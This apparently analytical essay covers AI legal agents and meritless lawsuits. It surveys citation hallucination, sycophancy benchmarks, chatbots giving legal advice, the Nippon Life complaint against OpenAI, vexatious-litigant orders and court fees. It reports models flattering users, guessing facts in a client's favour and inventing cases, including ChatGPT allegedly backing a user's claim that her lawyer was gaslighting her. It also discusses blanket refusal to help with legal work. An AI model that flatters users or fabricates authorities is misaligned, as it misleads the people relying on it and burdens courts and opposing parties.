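A weak claim can look strong if the agent supports it with a court decision that doesn't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compiles several measurements of this problem. Commercial legal research tools, including some advertised as free of such errors, gave false information on 17 to 33 per cent of queries in one evaluation. General-purpose models did so on at least 58 per cent. Newer models weren't reliably better across eight generations of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

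GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and an agent that can search a legal database should be able to catch a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It is harder to catch what *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) calls "misgrounding", citing a real case for something the court never decided, because somebody has to read the decision. A claimant without a lawyer probably won't read it, so the defendant or the judge has to.

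### Whether models question the client's story

Clients often leave out facts that hurt their case, or don't know which facts matter. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how AI deals with this. Legal experts took 461 disputes from published Chinese and American court opinions and wrote two versions of each, one with what a party believed and one with what the court found. One AI model plays the client and is given only the party's version. The model being tested plays the lawyer, has up to ten turns to ask questions, and then writes a memo. A panel of AI models compares the memo with the court's version. Human experts agreed with the panel on 95.5 per cent of the items they checked.

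GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, performed best of the 26 models. It collected 84 per cent of the relevant facts but asked only 58 per cent of the questions the experts thought a lawyer should ask. It also handled only 58 per cent of the facts correctly. Handling a fact correctly often meant recognising that the client's belief was wrong or unproven.

One client thought an employer owed them performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 per cent of the facts and made nothing up, but it accepted the client's theory that this was a case of unpaid wages. It never established whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus, and it scored zero on the legal issues. In another case, a client gave evasive answers about a photograph that had appeared online. The model Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with guesses that helped the client, such as that people could identify the person in the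 picture.

Models did nearly as well with argumentative clients as with cooperative ones, but they did worst with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk. This is worrying in AI legal agents, because someone who has never sued before may not know what to volunteer or when to object.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues regard a memo that contains most of the facts but handles them badly as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. Sycophancy is a plausible explanation for the bonus case, but a model that knew too little employment law would make the same mistake. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, so they don't show whether more legal knowledge would fix the problem.

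AI models commonly flatter users outside legal matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50 per cent more than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People trusted the flattering models more, which gives developers little reason to change them. It might also lead a tenant to prefer the chatbot most optimistic about getting the deposit back.

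Flattering advice can still be better than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people made a range of decisions with the help of a model that measurably flattered them. On average, their choices became more accurate where there was a right answer, and different people's choices became more alike. The participants also became more confident. According to the study, flattery may do more harm on subjects closer to people's identity. A dispute with a former landlord or employer could easily be such a subject, and someone with a poor case could lose money if extra confidence makes them refuse a fair settlement.

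Cohen-Sasson may be right that agreeable chatbots partly explain why judges dismiss more of the complaints that look AI-written, but nobody has shown it.

### Advice or a referral to a lawyer

AI companies used to limit the problem by having chatbots avoid legal advice. American law lets anyone give general legal information, but in most states a non-lawyer who applies the law to a particular person's situation is engaging in the unauthorised practice of law. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court cases about this offence into conversations with 23 models released since 2023. They counted 58.4 per cent of the responses as legal advice, and newer models gave significantly more of it.

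Company policy seems to have a large effect on whether models give legal advice. In its 2023 guidelines, Anthropic told its models to suggest a lawyer instead of giving specific advice, and it dropped this instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the policy change may not explain the whole difference.

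Escher and colleagues also conclude that models now send people to lawyers less often, but this evidence is weaker. A decline as steep as the one they found would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Models still suggested a lawyer or legal aid in 81 per cent of responses. The rate typically dropped by 12.6 percentage points between the first answer in a conversation and the second.

Referring people to lawyers is a poor way to filter small claims. A lawyer costs too much for a $900 claim, so a chatbot that only says "ask a lawyer" discourages people with good and bad claims alike. A better chatbot would ask about the facts that decide the case, but four lawyers who read 40 of the conversations found that the chatbots often didn't, which fits the results of DLawBench. In immigration cases, some steps the chatbots suggested could have brought people to the attention of officials who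 wanted to deport them. Forty conversations are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

### A missing experiment

There seems to be no good published test of whether AI models overrate their users' legal claims. One would be quite easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same facts of a deposit dispute twice, saying once that the user is the tenant and once that the user is the landlord, and ask each time how likely the user is to win. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent. If the model gives the tenant a 70 per cent chance and the landlord a 65 per cent chance, its estimates are too high by a combined 35 percentage points.

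Nobody needs to know who should win to run this test. But a model could pass it by giving everyone a 50 per cent chance, so the researchers should also use disputes that judges have already decided, preferably after the model's training ended. They could then ask the model to draft claims with no basis, such as a claim for a deposit that the landlord returned in full after 15 days, and count how often it refused, warned the user or simply drafted the claim.

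A larger trial would show how this affects real claims. People who contacted an online legal service could get either an ordinary chatbot or one that had to state the main weakness of the case, and a rough chance of winning, before it drafted anything. The researchers would track who sent a letter, who sued and what happened. They would also need lawyers to rate the cases of people who gave up, to check whether the chatbot had discouraged people with strong claims as well as those with weak ones.

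### A simulated labour dispute

AI agents that can play clients may also be able to play whole societies, which would let researchers test the effects of cheaper litigation without waiting for real courts. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a company and its three workers in an isolated town for four months. The company tried to maximise its profit and could cut wages, demand overtime or spend less on safety. The workers could negotiate, strike, sabotage equipment or sue. The same AI model also played the lawmakers and judges.

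In one comparison, suing was either free or required a worker to pay a fee and be counted absent from work. Workers' welfare, measured by an index of their cash, hours, wages and safety, averaged 74.72 when suing was free and 69.63 when it was not. Workers who had to pay spent more of their time on normal work. Wang and colleagues suggest that real governments may need to subsidise workers' lawsuits.

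The simulation also has a version of deterrence. When the lawmakers closed one loophole, the company looked for another, so each new law lost some of its benefit. Shavell's basic model leaves this out.

The result is very weak evidence about real courts. Each version was run only six times. If the reported spread is between runs, a gap of five points would appear by chance about one time in three. The index leaves out what lawsuits cost the company and the court, and the simulated court has no queue, so extra cases don't delay other cases.

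There is also little reason to think the agents behave like real people. The model's training data presumably included many arguments that expensive courts hurt workers, and its output may reflect those arguments. A separate part of the study simulated 10,000 people in a bar fight. In one country, 12 per cent of them committed an assault when simulated with Meta's Llama 3.3, compared with 0.25 per cent with Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. The country's recorded assault rate is 0.26 per cent. A result about lawsuits from a single model could easily be as wrong as the Llama figure.

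### Services people can already use

Garfield is probably the clearest example of an AI that runs a claim. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised it as a law firm in 2025. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. At launch, it charged £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter threatening to sue and £50 for preparing a claim form.

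A Garfield client chooses the claim by supplying an unpaid invoice, and has to approve each step. The system is not allowed to suggest case law, which removes the most obvious opportunity to invent it. Solicitors at the firm are responsible for the system's work, and planned to check every document at first and a sample later.

These are sensible precautions, and an invoice is a fairly good filter because it shows roughly who owes what, though not whether the work was any good. A builder's customer withholding £2,000 over a leaking roof may get a letter that is accurate about the invoice but doesn't mention the leak. The firm earns the same £7.50 whether or not the customer owes the money, so it depends on its clients' honesty and its solicitors' checks.

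The American company DoNotPay began by helping people contest parking tickets and later advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Subscribers could use it to write demand letters and court documents for many kinds of dispute. They chose their own claims and paid the same however many letters they sent, so they had little reason to leave out weak claims.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its AI worked as well as a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. A final FTC order in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming to perform like a lawyer without evidence. The order protects customers from bad legal documents but does little for people who receive baseless demands. If DoNotPay wrote such demands as well as any lawyer, it could still comply with the order.

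One of DoNotPay's features would supposedly check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, but the FTC said it didn't work. Other companies look for violations on behalf of claimants. Darrow, for example, searches public information for signs that a company has broken the law and offers possible cases to claimants' law firms. The firms then decide whether to sue, but this does little to screen out weak claims when defendants would rather pay than fight, as the patent cases show.

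Outsiders can't tell how many claims any of these services rejects. A regulator could ask each service for that number, and for the share of claims its clients win, settle and drop. A service that handled 10,000 claims and rejected almost none might not be checking them at all.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March alleges in detail that ChatGPT failed to filter a claim. Kalish writes that the insurer's lawsuit is among the first over whether an AI company is liable for legal papers its chatbot wrote. No court has ruled on the allegations.

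According to the complaint, a woman's lawyer told her that her settlement was final. She pasted his message into ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. A judge rejected it about three weeks later because "second thoughts" weren't a valid reason.

By then she had started a new lawsuit against two other companies, and she soon added Nippon Life to it. The complaint lists 44 motions and similar filings in that suit, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept disputed facts as established. One filing cited a nonexistent case, *Carr v. Gateway*. When Nippon Life asked about the case, ChatGPT summarized it and gave the same false citation.

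Besides unlicensed practice, Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and helping the woman abuse the legal process. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and can't have the knowledge or intent the accusations require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October 2026.

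If the allegations are true, a chatbot revived a bad claim that a human lawyer had filtered out. But this is only one case, and lawsuits like it don't show how often chatbots talk people out of claims, because defendants don't sue when that happens.

The court's grounds for ruling could matter more than who wins. The licensing law covers good advice as well as bad, so liability under it would give OpenAI a reason to refuse legal help to everyone, including the tenant with a sound claim for $900. Liability for helping someone break a settlement they had described to the chatbot would be narrower. OpenAI could avoid much of that liability by training ChatGPT to ask whether a user has already settled and to explain what settling means.

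Even narrow liability could make developers too cautious, because they would pay for the harm from bad claims but receive almost none of the benefit from good ones. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, and helping with a lawsuit carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $300,000 bill, the expected cost of helping is $30. The developer would do better to refuse, although the subscriber might have recovered $900.

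A company can also change its written rules without changing what its chatbot does. According to Nippon Life's complaint, OpenAI amended its terms in October 2025 to stop people using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. When Escher and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in 2026, the models gave legal advice in an average of 76 per cent of responses, the highest rate of any provider tested.

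## Rules against vexatious litigants

A vexatious litigant is a person whose right to file claims has been restricted by a court because they repeatedly brought meritless ones. The court usually issues a pre-filing order, which requires the person to get permission before filing a new claim. Courts have long used these orders to limit claims that serve one person at other people's expense. Each order applies to one person, so these orders do little about an AI legal agent that thousands of people use once each.

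### England's rules

England's first law against vexatious litigants was the Vexatious Actions Act 1896. *Alexander Chaffers and the Genesis of the Vexatious Actions Act 1896* (Taggart, 2004) attributes it mainly to the "litigation mania" of one man, Chaffers. The Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, told Parliament that certain people were going from court to court suing the Lord Chancellor, the Archbishop of Canterbury and other public men (Hansard, *HC Deb 08 August 1896 vol 44 c259*). The Act let him ask the High Court to stop such a person from starting any case without its permission.

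The modern rule is in section 42 of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*. Before making an order, the High Court has to be satisfied that the person has "habitually and persistently" brought vexatious claims or applications without reasonable grounds. Judges don't have to go through every old case in detail. A judge held in 1897 that they should consider how many cases there were, what they were generally about and how they ended.

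In the High Court case *HM Attorney General v Paul Richards* (2025), a man had brought about 100 small claims under several names, mostly over mobile phones that he said had never arrived or that nobody had repaired. Only one claim seems to have reached trial, and he lost it. The judges inferred that each claim cost more to defend than it was worth, so he might hope for a payment he wasn't owed. Rosenberg and Shavell's model of nuisance suits describes the same tactic.

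The man now needs the High Court's permission to bring any civil case. The court can grant permission only if the claim has reasonable grounds and doesn't abuse the court's process, and he can't appeal a refusal. A section 42 order lasts indefinitely unless the court sets an end date. Getting an order can also take a long time. The Attorney General started this case in 2023 and won it in October 2025, and the man filed about 20 more claims after the start of 2023.

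Civil restraint orders are quicker because judges can make them without the Attorney General. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C* requires a judge who dismisses a claim as "totally without merit" to consider making one. There are three levels. If a tenant loses a claim over a deposit and then makes two meritless applications in the same case, the judge can make a limited order, which stops further applications in that case. If the tenant then brings meritless claims against the landlord's brother and the letting agent, a more senior judge can make an extended order, which covers anything connected with the deposit. New Law Journal's *CFC 26 Ltd and another v Brown Shipley & Co Ltd* (2017) reports that an extended order requires at least three meritless claims or applications. If the tenant then sues the neighbours and the council, a general order can cover every subject.

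If someone under one of these orders files without permission, the court dismisses the claim automatically and the other side doesn't have to respond. This makes nuisance suits pointless, because a defendant who can safely ignore a claim won't pay to end it. To get permission, the person must give the other side at least seven days' notice, and a judge then decides on paper. They must also pay the full court fee, which they get back if they succeed, according to the government's *Civil restraint orders* (2014). They need a judge's permission to ask the court to lift the order, too.

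### California and the US federal courts

California's Code of Civil Procedure has a more mechanical test. A judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if they have brought and lost at least five cases in seven years without a lawyer. Cases they left pending for two years without a good reason also count toward the five. Small claims cases don't count, so a tenant could lose five deposit claims there without meeting this test. A judge can also declare someone vexatious if they keep suing over a dispute a court has already decided, or keep filing baseless motions.

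A defendant sued by a vexatious litigant can ask the judge to make the claimant put up money for the defendant's costs. If the claim has no reasonable chance of success and the claimant doesn't pay, the case ends. The judge can also make a pre-filing order, which bars the person from starting a case in California's courts without a lawyer unless a senior judge finds that the case has merit and isn't meant to harass or delay. The order has no end date. To get it lifted, the person must show that the relevant facts have changed and that lifting it would be just. If the request is refused, they must wait a year before asking again.

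Federal judges don't apply a fixed number of filings when deciding whether someone is a vexatious litigant. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the federal appeals court for the western states set four conditions for a pre-filing order. The judge must give the person notice and a chance to object, list the filings that justify the order, find that they were frivolous or harassing, and make the order no broader than necessary. The appeals court threw out the order against De Long, partly because the judge had issued it without notice.

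A federal judge in Alaska followed these steps in August 2026, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026). A woman representing herself had filed 71 cases in a year, 63 of them in about two months. The judge proposed that the court screen every new case, motion or document from her before accepting it, and gave her 30 days to object. Alaska News mentions no use of AI, so one person can apparently file almost a case a day without it.

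| Order | What triggers it | What needs permission | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, section 42 | Habitual and persistent vexatious claims | Any civil case or application | Indefinitely, unless the court sets an end date |
| England, limited | Two meritless applications | Further applications in the same case | Usually until the case ends |
| England, extended | At least three meritless claims or applications | Anything related to the dispute | Up to three years, renewable |
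| England, general | Persistent meritless claims that an extended order wouldn't stop | Any claim in the courts it names | Up to three years, renewable |
| California | Five lost cases in seven years, among other tests | New cases without a lawyer | Until a court lifts it |
| US federal courts | A record of frivolous or harassing filings | Whatever the judge specifies | Usually until a court lifts it |

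### Whether the orders work

Very few people are under section 42 orders, the strictest kind in England. The government's list, *Vexatious litigants*, had 193 entries in May 2025, going back to 1950. Only 12 of the orders date from 2010 or later, compared with more than 50 from the previous decade, probably because judges have had less need for the Attorney General since they got the three restraint orders in 2004. Even if the restraint orders outnumber the section 42 orders many times over, they affect a tiny share of people in courts that receive more than a million claims a year.

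Schmitz and colleagues think vexatious litigants have been rare enough for courts to deal with case by case because suing takes effort, and that AI agents could make them much more common. This seems plausible, although effort and expense don't deter some of these people in the usual way. *Unusually Persistent Complainants* (Lester et al., 2004) compared very persistent complainants to Australian ombudsmen with ordinary ones. The persistent ones kept going for longer, sent far more material, and often wanted vindication or retribution, which an ombudsman can't provide. Someone like this may sue almost regardless of the effort or money it takes, so the main limit on them is how much they can write, which AI removes.

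There seems to be no published study of whether the orders reduce filings. Individual cases suggest that the orders stop many claims, but that the person still wants to sue. The man with the mobile phone claims was already under a temporary injunction when the High Court made its order, and he kept applying for permission to sue and being turned down. In another case, the Attorney General told the High Court that a man had brought claims in breach of general restraint orders.

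People also find ways around the orders. In *Sartipy (aka Hamila Sartipy) v Tigris Industries Inc* (2019), a court struck out a claim because the claimant was acting for somebody who was under an extended order. After judges dismissed her lawsuits, the Alaskan woman filed more than 60 motions to reopen old cases, which an order limited to new lawsuits would not have stopped. She has also filed many suits in the state courts, which the proposed order doesn't cover.

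Simply comparing filings before and after an order would exaggerate its effect. If someone files four claims one year, six the next and 30 the year after, and a judge then makes an order, filings would probably have fallen from 30 even without it, because judges tend to make orders when people are filing the most claims.

California's test allows a better comparison. Researchers could follow people with four recent losses and people with five, who should be fairly similar apart from the risk of an order. They would have to count cases in federal courts and other states, in case people filed there instead, and requests for permission to file, because courts have to read those too.

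### The right of access to court

The main objection to these orders is that everyone has a right to go to court, even people who have abused that right. Hansard's *HC Deb 10 August 1896 vol 44 cc456-7* records that T. M. Healy, an Irish member of Parliament, called the 1896 bill "class legislation". He argued that the government stepped in only when great people were the targets, and would have done nothing for poor men and women. The Attorney General admitted that there had been only three or four cases in ten years. Another member proposed that the Act should expire at the end of 1907, but Parliament rejected this by 141 to 39.

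Courts have since answered that an order screens claims rather than banning them. In the mobile phone case, the High Court called section 42 orders draconian but found them compatible with the right to a fair hearing in the European Convention on Human Rights, because a judge will let a proper claim through. The Alaskan judge made much the same argument. American courts also recognise a constitutional right of access to the courts, and the US Court of Federal Claims (2025) repeated an earlier description of orders against filing as "an extreme remedy".

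Appeal judges do enforce the safeguards. In December 2025, the British Columbia Court of Appeal overturned a vexatious litigant finding because the lower court judge had used an unfair procedure, according to *B.C. court overturns ruling on vexatious litigant finding and special costs* (Khan, 2025).

An order against a vexatious litigant can be defended as only a filter if the filter is accurate and affordable. A judge who screens the litigant's new claims may not have an open mind, but does at least read them. Some Florida courts reject everything the litigant files unless a member of the Florida Bar signs it. Somebody with a sound $900 claim then has to find a lawyer who will take it, so for small claims the requirement is very close to a ban.

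### Rulings on people who used AI

Judges have applied these rules to several self-represented litigants who used AI. In December 2025, a federal judge in Ohio declared a man claiming disability benefits vexatious, fined him $1,500 and restricted his filings. The judge pointed to the man's repeated failure to appear and his use of AI that invented citations (Mealey's, 2025, *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant*). In April 2026, Canada's Federal Court barred another man from suing without permission, relying on his repeated complaints and lawsuits and his "AI-tainted filings" (Khan, 2026, *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions*).

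Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal has been especially active. In *Avery v. Beauzil* (May 2026), it told its clerk to reject a self-represented litigant's filings unless a Florida lawyer signed them. It also held that American disability law didn't give the litigant a right to use AI, according to the headline of *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026). In November the same court issued a similar order against a disbarred lawyer representing himself. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that he had filed more than 70 documents in a lower court since April 2025, many of them written with AI.

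The court's best-known warning, in September 2026, concerned a practising family lawyer. The judges called her motion frivolous and said that both lawyers and self-represented litigants could use AI to overwhelm busy courts with confusing documents. They told her they might refer her to the Florida Bar for discipline. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she denies using AI for any court filing. An order requiring a lawyer's signature would not have helped here, because a lawyer filed the motion.

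In October 2026, the British Columbia Court of Appeal dealt with a self-represented man who said he had used AI to prepare his arguments. Justice Susan Griffin wrote that courts were receiving long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible documents, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them. She warned that judges wouldn't always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument was baseless (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Mach doesn't mention any restriction on the man's future filings.

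It is much faster for courts to spend less time on bad arguments than to make an order against each person who files them. But this could hurt people who have a good claim if a chatbot writes their filing and puts the claim deep in a long document.

In several of these cases, invented citations made the judge's job easier. A judge can check in a minute that a case doesn't exist, and a litigant who keeps citing such cases after a warning is hard to excuse. As AI systems get better at checking their own citations, invented ones should become rarer. Judges will then have to show that the claims themselves are hopeless, which takes longer when the documents look professional.

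### Ten thousand people with one claim each

Suppose 10,000 people use the same AI legal agent to file one claim each, and 6,000 of the claims are hopeless. If one person had filed those 6,000 claims, an English judge could have made an extended order after the third claim, and a California judge could have acted after the fifth loss. But each of the 6,000 claimants has lost only once, so none of them meets either threshold.

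This already seems to be happening on a smaller scale. In Cohen-Sasson's study, most of the complaints that looked AI-written came from names that were new to the data. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies keep seeing the same debunked arguments in lawsuits by different self-represented people. In *Avery*, the Florida judges remarked that they had seen one AI-invented argument "often".

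*Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, by the Florida law firm RumbergerKirk, quotes a judge on why such cases take so much work. Self-represented litigants usually haven't been to court before and can't tell why a chatbot's answer might be wrong, so they include it in their filings "to see what happens". The other side and the court then have to explain why something that sounds right isn't. Somebody who sues often may eventually learn from that explanation, but the chatbot's many other users never see it.

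The rules also apply late. California's main test counts only cases that the person has lost or left pending for two years. An AI legal agent could file 50 cases for one person in a day, and that person would have no losses until a judge decided one of them. If each case cost a defendant $1,000 to answer, defendants could spend $50,000 before anyone could ask for an order. This mattered less when writing 50 complaints took a year, because the person would usually lose the first cases before filing the last ones.

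Claims that settle are another gap. If a defendant pays $180 to settle a bad claim, it generally doesn't count as a loss for the plaintiff, because the defendant hasn't won. Demand letters don't count either, because nobody has filed a case. It would be hard to use these rules against a patent assertion entity that settles nearly all its cases and drops the rest before a judge can call them meritless, or against a debt collector who wins by default against people who don't owe the money.

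Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity checks into the services most exposed to AI-assisted requests. The checks would help against people who hide behind several names, like the man with the mobile phone claims, but not against 10,000 people who each sue once under their own names.

### Rules for the tool or its provider

A court could respond by restricting the AI system or the company that runs it. There is a partial precedent in England, where judges can already make an order against someone who is behind other people's claims. In one case summarised by Casemine, a legal database, the court treated a man as the real party behind claims by companies connected with him. It drew on an older rule about outsiders who fund and control a lawsuit.

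That reasoning could apply to the operator of a claim-finding system. A company that picks the claims, pays the fees, decides when to settle and keeps 30 per cent has a good deal of control. The reasoning applies much less well to the provider of a general chatbot, because the user decides whether to sue and files the documents, and the provider may not know about the lawsuit.

Counting baseless claims would give the wrong result even for the claim-finding company. If it filed 10,000 claims and one in 1,000 was baseless, it would have filed ten baseless claims, more than three times the minimum for an extended order. A careless rival that filed two claims, both baseless, would be below the threshold. The court would therefore have to look at the share of claims that were baseless.

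A fair share is hard to calculate, though. Self-represented litigants won outright in under 1 per cent of the federal cases that Shah and Levy followed for 180 days, so almost any tool they used would have a very poor record. The court would have to compare a tool's users with similar people who didn't use it. Even then, a tool that helped people with difficult but valid claims could look worse than one that took only easy cases, so its provider might turn those people away.

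Courts would also need to know which tool each person had used. At least eight of Florida's 20 judicial circuits ordered people to disclose their use of AI, and one of them made filers name the tool, according to RumbergerKirk. Under a Florida Supreme Court (2026) rule that took effect in June, whoever signs a document must confirm that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate, whichever tool they used. This rule is simpler to enforce, but it doesn't give courts the records they would need to spot a bad tool.

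If people faced extra scrutiny for naming a certain tool, many wouldn't name it. Detection software is too unreliable to catch them, as the Stanford tests showed. A provider could also rename its product, or put each type of claim in a separate company, as some PAEs do with patents. Some AI models run on the user's own computer, so there may be no provider to restrict.

The most serious problem is unfairness to the other users. In the example with 10,000 claimants, a pre-filing order against the tool would make 4,000 people with reasonable claims ask for permission to file because of what strangers had done. None of them would have had notice or a chance to object, and the order would hardly be narrow, so it would fail the conditions in *De Long*. Reviewing the requests would also take up a lot of court time. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each, 10,000 requests would take 2,500 hours, well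 over a year's work.

It would probably be better to correct the repeated mistake than to restrict each litigant who makes it. If a court noticed the same false argument about mortgages in dozens of cases, it could refer the argument to a regulator, which would give the main AI providers 30 days to make their systems warn users about it. The regulator could then test the systems by describing a typical mortgage dispute and checking the responses. One correction would reach every user of a system, including people who hadn't sued yet, which no order against an individual can do.

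Legislatures would have to create this power, since courts generally can't give orders to companies that aren't involved in a case. It could also be abused, since a bank would benefit if regulators treated every argument against banks as a known error. And courts sometimes accept arguments they used to reject. Providers should therefore have to tell users that courts have rejected an argument, and why, but not refuse to help them make it.

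## What fees and sanctions do to the number and quality of claims

Unlike a court order against one person, a fee applies to all of 10,000 people who each sue once, starting with the first claim. A government can also introduce a fee quickly. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones, according to Schmitz and colleagues. A court fee could likewise replace some of the effort that AI has removed from suing.

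A fee could deter sound claims but not weak ones. If AI cuts the cost of suing to $200, a sound claim with a 90 per cent chance of winning $300 becomes worth bringing. A new $100 fee would deter that claim, but not a weak one with a 10 per cent chance of winning $6,000. In practice, the effect depends on who pays the fee and whether they get it back if they win.

### Prisoners' lawsuits in the United States

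*Inmate Litigation* (Schlanger, 2003) reports that American prisoners brought about 40,000 federal lawsuits in 1995, nearly a fifth of all federal civil cases. Federal courts usually waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 ended this waiver for prisoners, who can pay in instalments but must eventually pay in full. Under the Act's "three-strikes" rule, a prisoner who has had three cases or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient must pay the whole fee before filing another, unless they are in imminent danger of serious physical injury.

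Prisoners' filings fell from 39,053 in 1995 to 26,095 in 1997, even though the prison population was growing. *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood* (Schlanger, 2015) reports that the rate fell from 24.6 lawsuits per 1,000 prisoners in 1995 to 9.6 in 2007. By 2018, it had recovered only to about 12.

Prisoners succeeded less often after the Act, though they should have succeeded more often if it had mainly removed bad cases. *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases* (Schlanger, 2021) reports that the share of cases in which they had any apparent success, including settlements, fell from 13.8 per cent in 1995 to 9.1 per cent in 2006, and was 12.8 per cent in 2020. Applying these rates to the number of judgments gives about 5,400 successful cases in 1995 and 2,000 in 2006, a fall of more than 60 per cent. Unsuccessful cases fell by only about 40 per cent over the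 same period.

The same Act made cases harder to win, so the fee isn't the only explanation. Courts reject claims from prisoners who made a mistake in the prison's grievance procedure, and some courts reject claims that don't involve a physical injury. The Act also limited what defendants have to pay a winning prisoner's lawyer. Prisoners represented themselves in 83 per cent of the cases that ended in 1996 and 96 per cent of those that ended in 2000. Success rates had begun to fall even before the Act.

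Differences between states also suggest that the fee caused only part of the decline in filings. Prisoners everywhere faced the same federal fee, but between 1995 and 2012 the filing rate fell by 88 per cent in Iowa and only 5 per cent in California. Schlanger leaves the reasons for this variation to future research.

Still, the fee is high compared with what prisoners win. It was $350 in 2012, when the median award to a prisoner who won damages at trial was $1,525. Even if winners get the fee back, paying it for a chance at an award of that size is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 19 per cent. Prisoners won about 12 per cent of their trials that year. A prisoner earning 25 cents an hour would have to work 1,400 hours to pay the fee.

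A prisoner can get a strike under the three-strikes rule without acting in bad faith, although the rule looks more like a test of merit. A complaint that leaves out important facts may be legally insufficient even if the guards did what the prisoner says. A prisoner without a lawyer could use up all three strikes on poorly written complaints about real abuse.

### Employment tribunals in Britain

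Employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers. Bringing a claim was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees, partly to discourage weak claims. A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £390 to take to a hearing. A more complex claim, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £1,200.

Claims by individuals fell from about 54,000 in the year before the fees to about 18,000 in the first full year after them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals*. The ministry estimated that the improving economy would have reduced these claims by only about 8 per cent.

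The claims still brought after fees were introduced were no stronger. The share that succeeded fell from 16 per cent in June 2013 to 12 per cent in January 2014, and was about 13 per cent in September 2015. The share that failed had been rising since before the fees, so the Ministry of Justice concluded that the fees hadn't changed outcomes significantly. Applying these rates to the number of claims suggests that successful claims fell from about 8,600 a year to 2,200. The estimate is rough because the ministry counted the outcome of each complaint, and one claim can contain several.

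The fees mostly removed small claims. A worker owed £500 in wages had to pay £390 to get to a hearing, and the tribunal would usually order the employer to repay the fee if the worker won. But only about half of the workers who won got all their money. If workers who win have a 50 per cent chance of being paid in full and otherwise get nothing, a worker with an 80 per cent chance of winning the £500 would get back £356 on average, including the repaid fee, which is less than the £390 fee. On the same assumption, a worker with a 20 per cent chance of winning £13,760 for discrimination would get back £1,496 on average, more than the £1,200 fee.

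Awards changed in the way this example suggests. Before the fees, 34 per cent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000, but by 2015/16 only 8 per cent did. The median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. Judges also reported a particularly large fall in claims over unpaid wages and holiday pay.

A small study of people who went to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, found the same problem. Eurofound's *UK fees regime for employment tribunals hits women and the low paid* reports that four in five of the 182 cases had at least an even chance of success, but only 31 per cent of those were likely or certain to go to a tribunal. The sample isn't representative of all workers with a dispute, but it shows that many people with good claims were giving up.

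The fees also made threats to sue less credible. An employer has little reason to settle a claim that the worker may be unable to afford, and some employers reportedly delayed negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. The government had expected fees to encourage early settlement, but Acas, the public conciliation service, settled 33 per cent of tribunal claims in the year before the fees and 31 per cent in 2015/16.

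### Why the Supreme Court struck down the fees

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees. In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the fees had been unlawful from the start because they prevented people from accessing justice.

The government argued that nobody had proved they couldn't afford the fees, and that the poorest workers could have them waived. It had expected about 77 per cent of claimants to get at least some help, but by 2016 only about 29 per cent did. A household with £3,000 in savings usually had to pay in full. By the government's own reasoning, a couple on the minimum wage with two children could afford a claim if they gave up buying clothes and some other ordinary spending for about a month. The judges said that a fee isn't affordable if people have to make sacrifices like that, and that even an affordable fee can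 block access to justice if it makes a claim pointless.

The government hadn't shown that it needed to charge so much. The fees had not improved the quality of claims or led to more settlements, and they recovered only 17 to 19 per cent of the tribunals' costs instead of the expected third. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, pointed out that lower fees might have raised as much money by attracting more claims.

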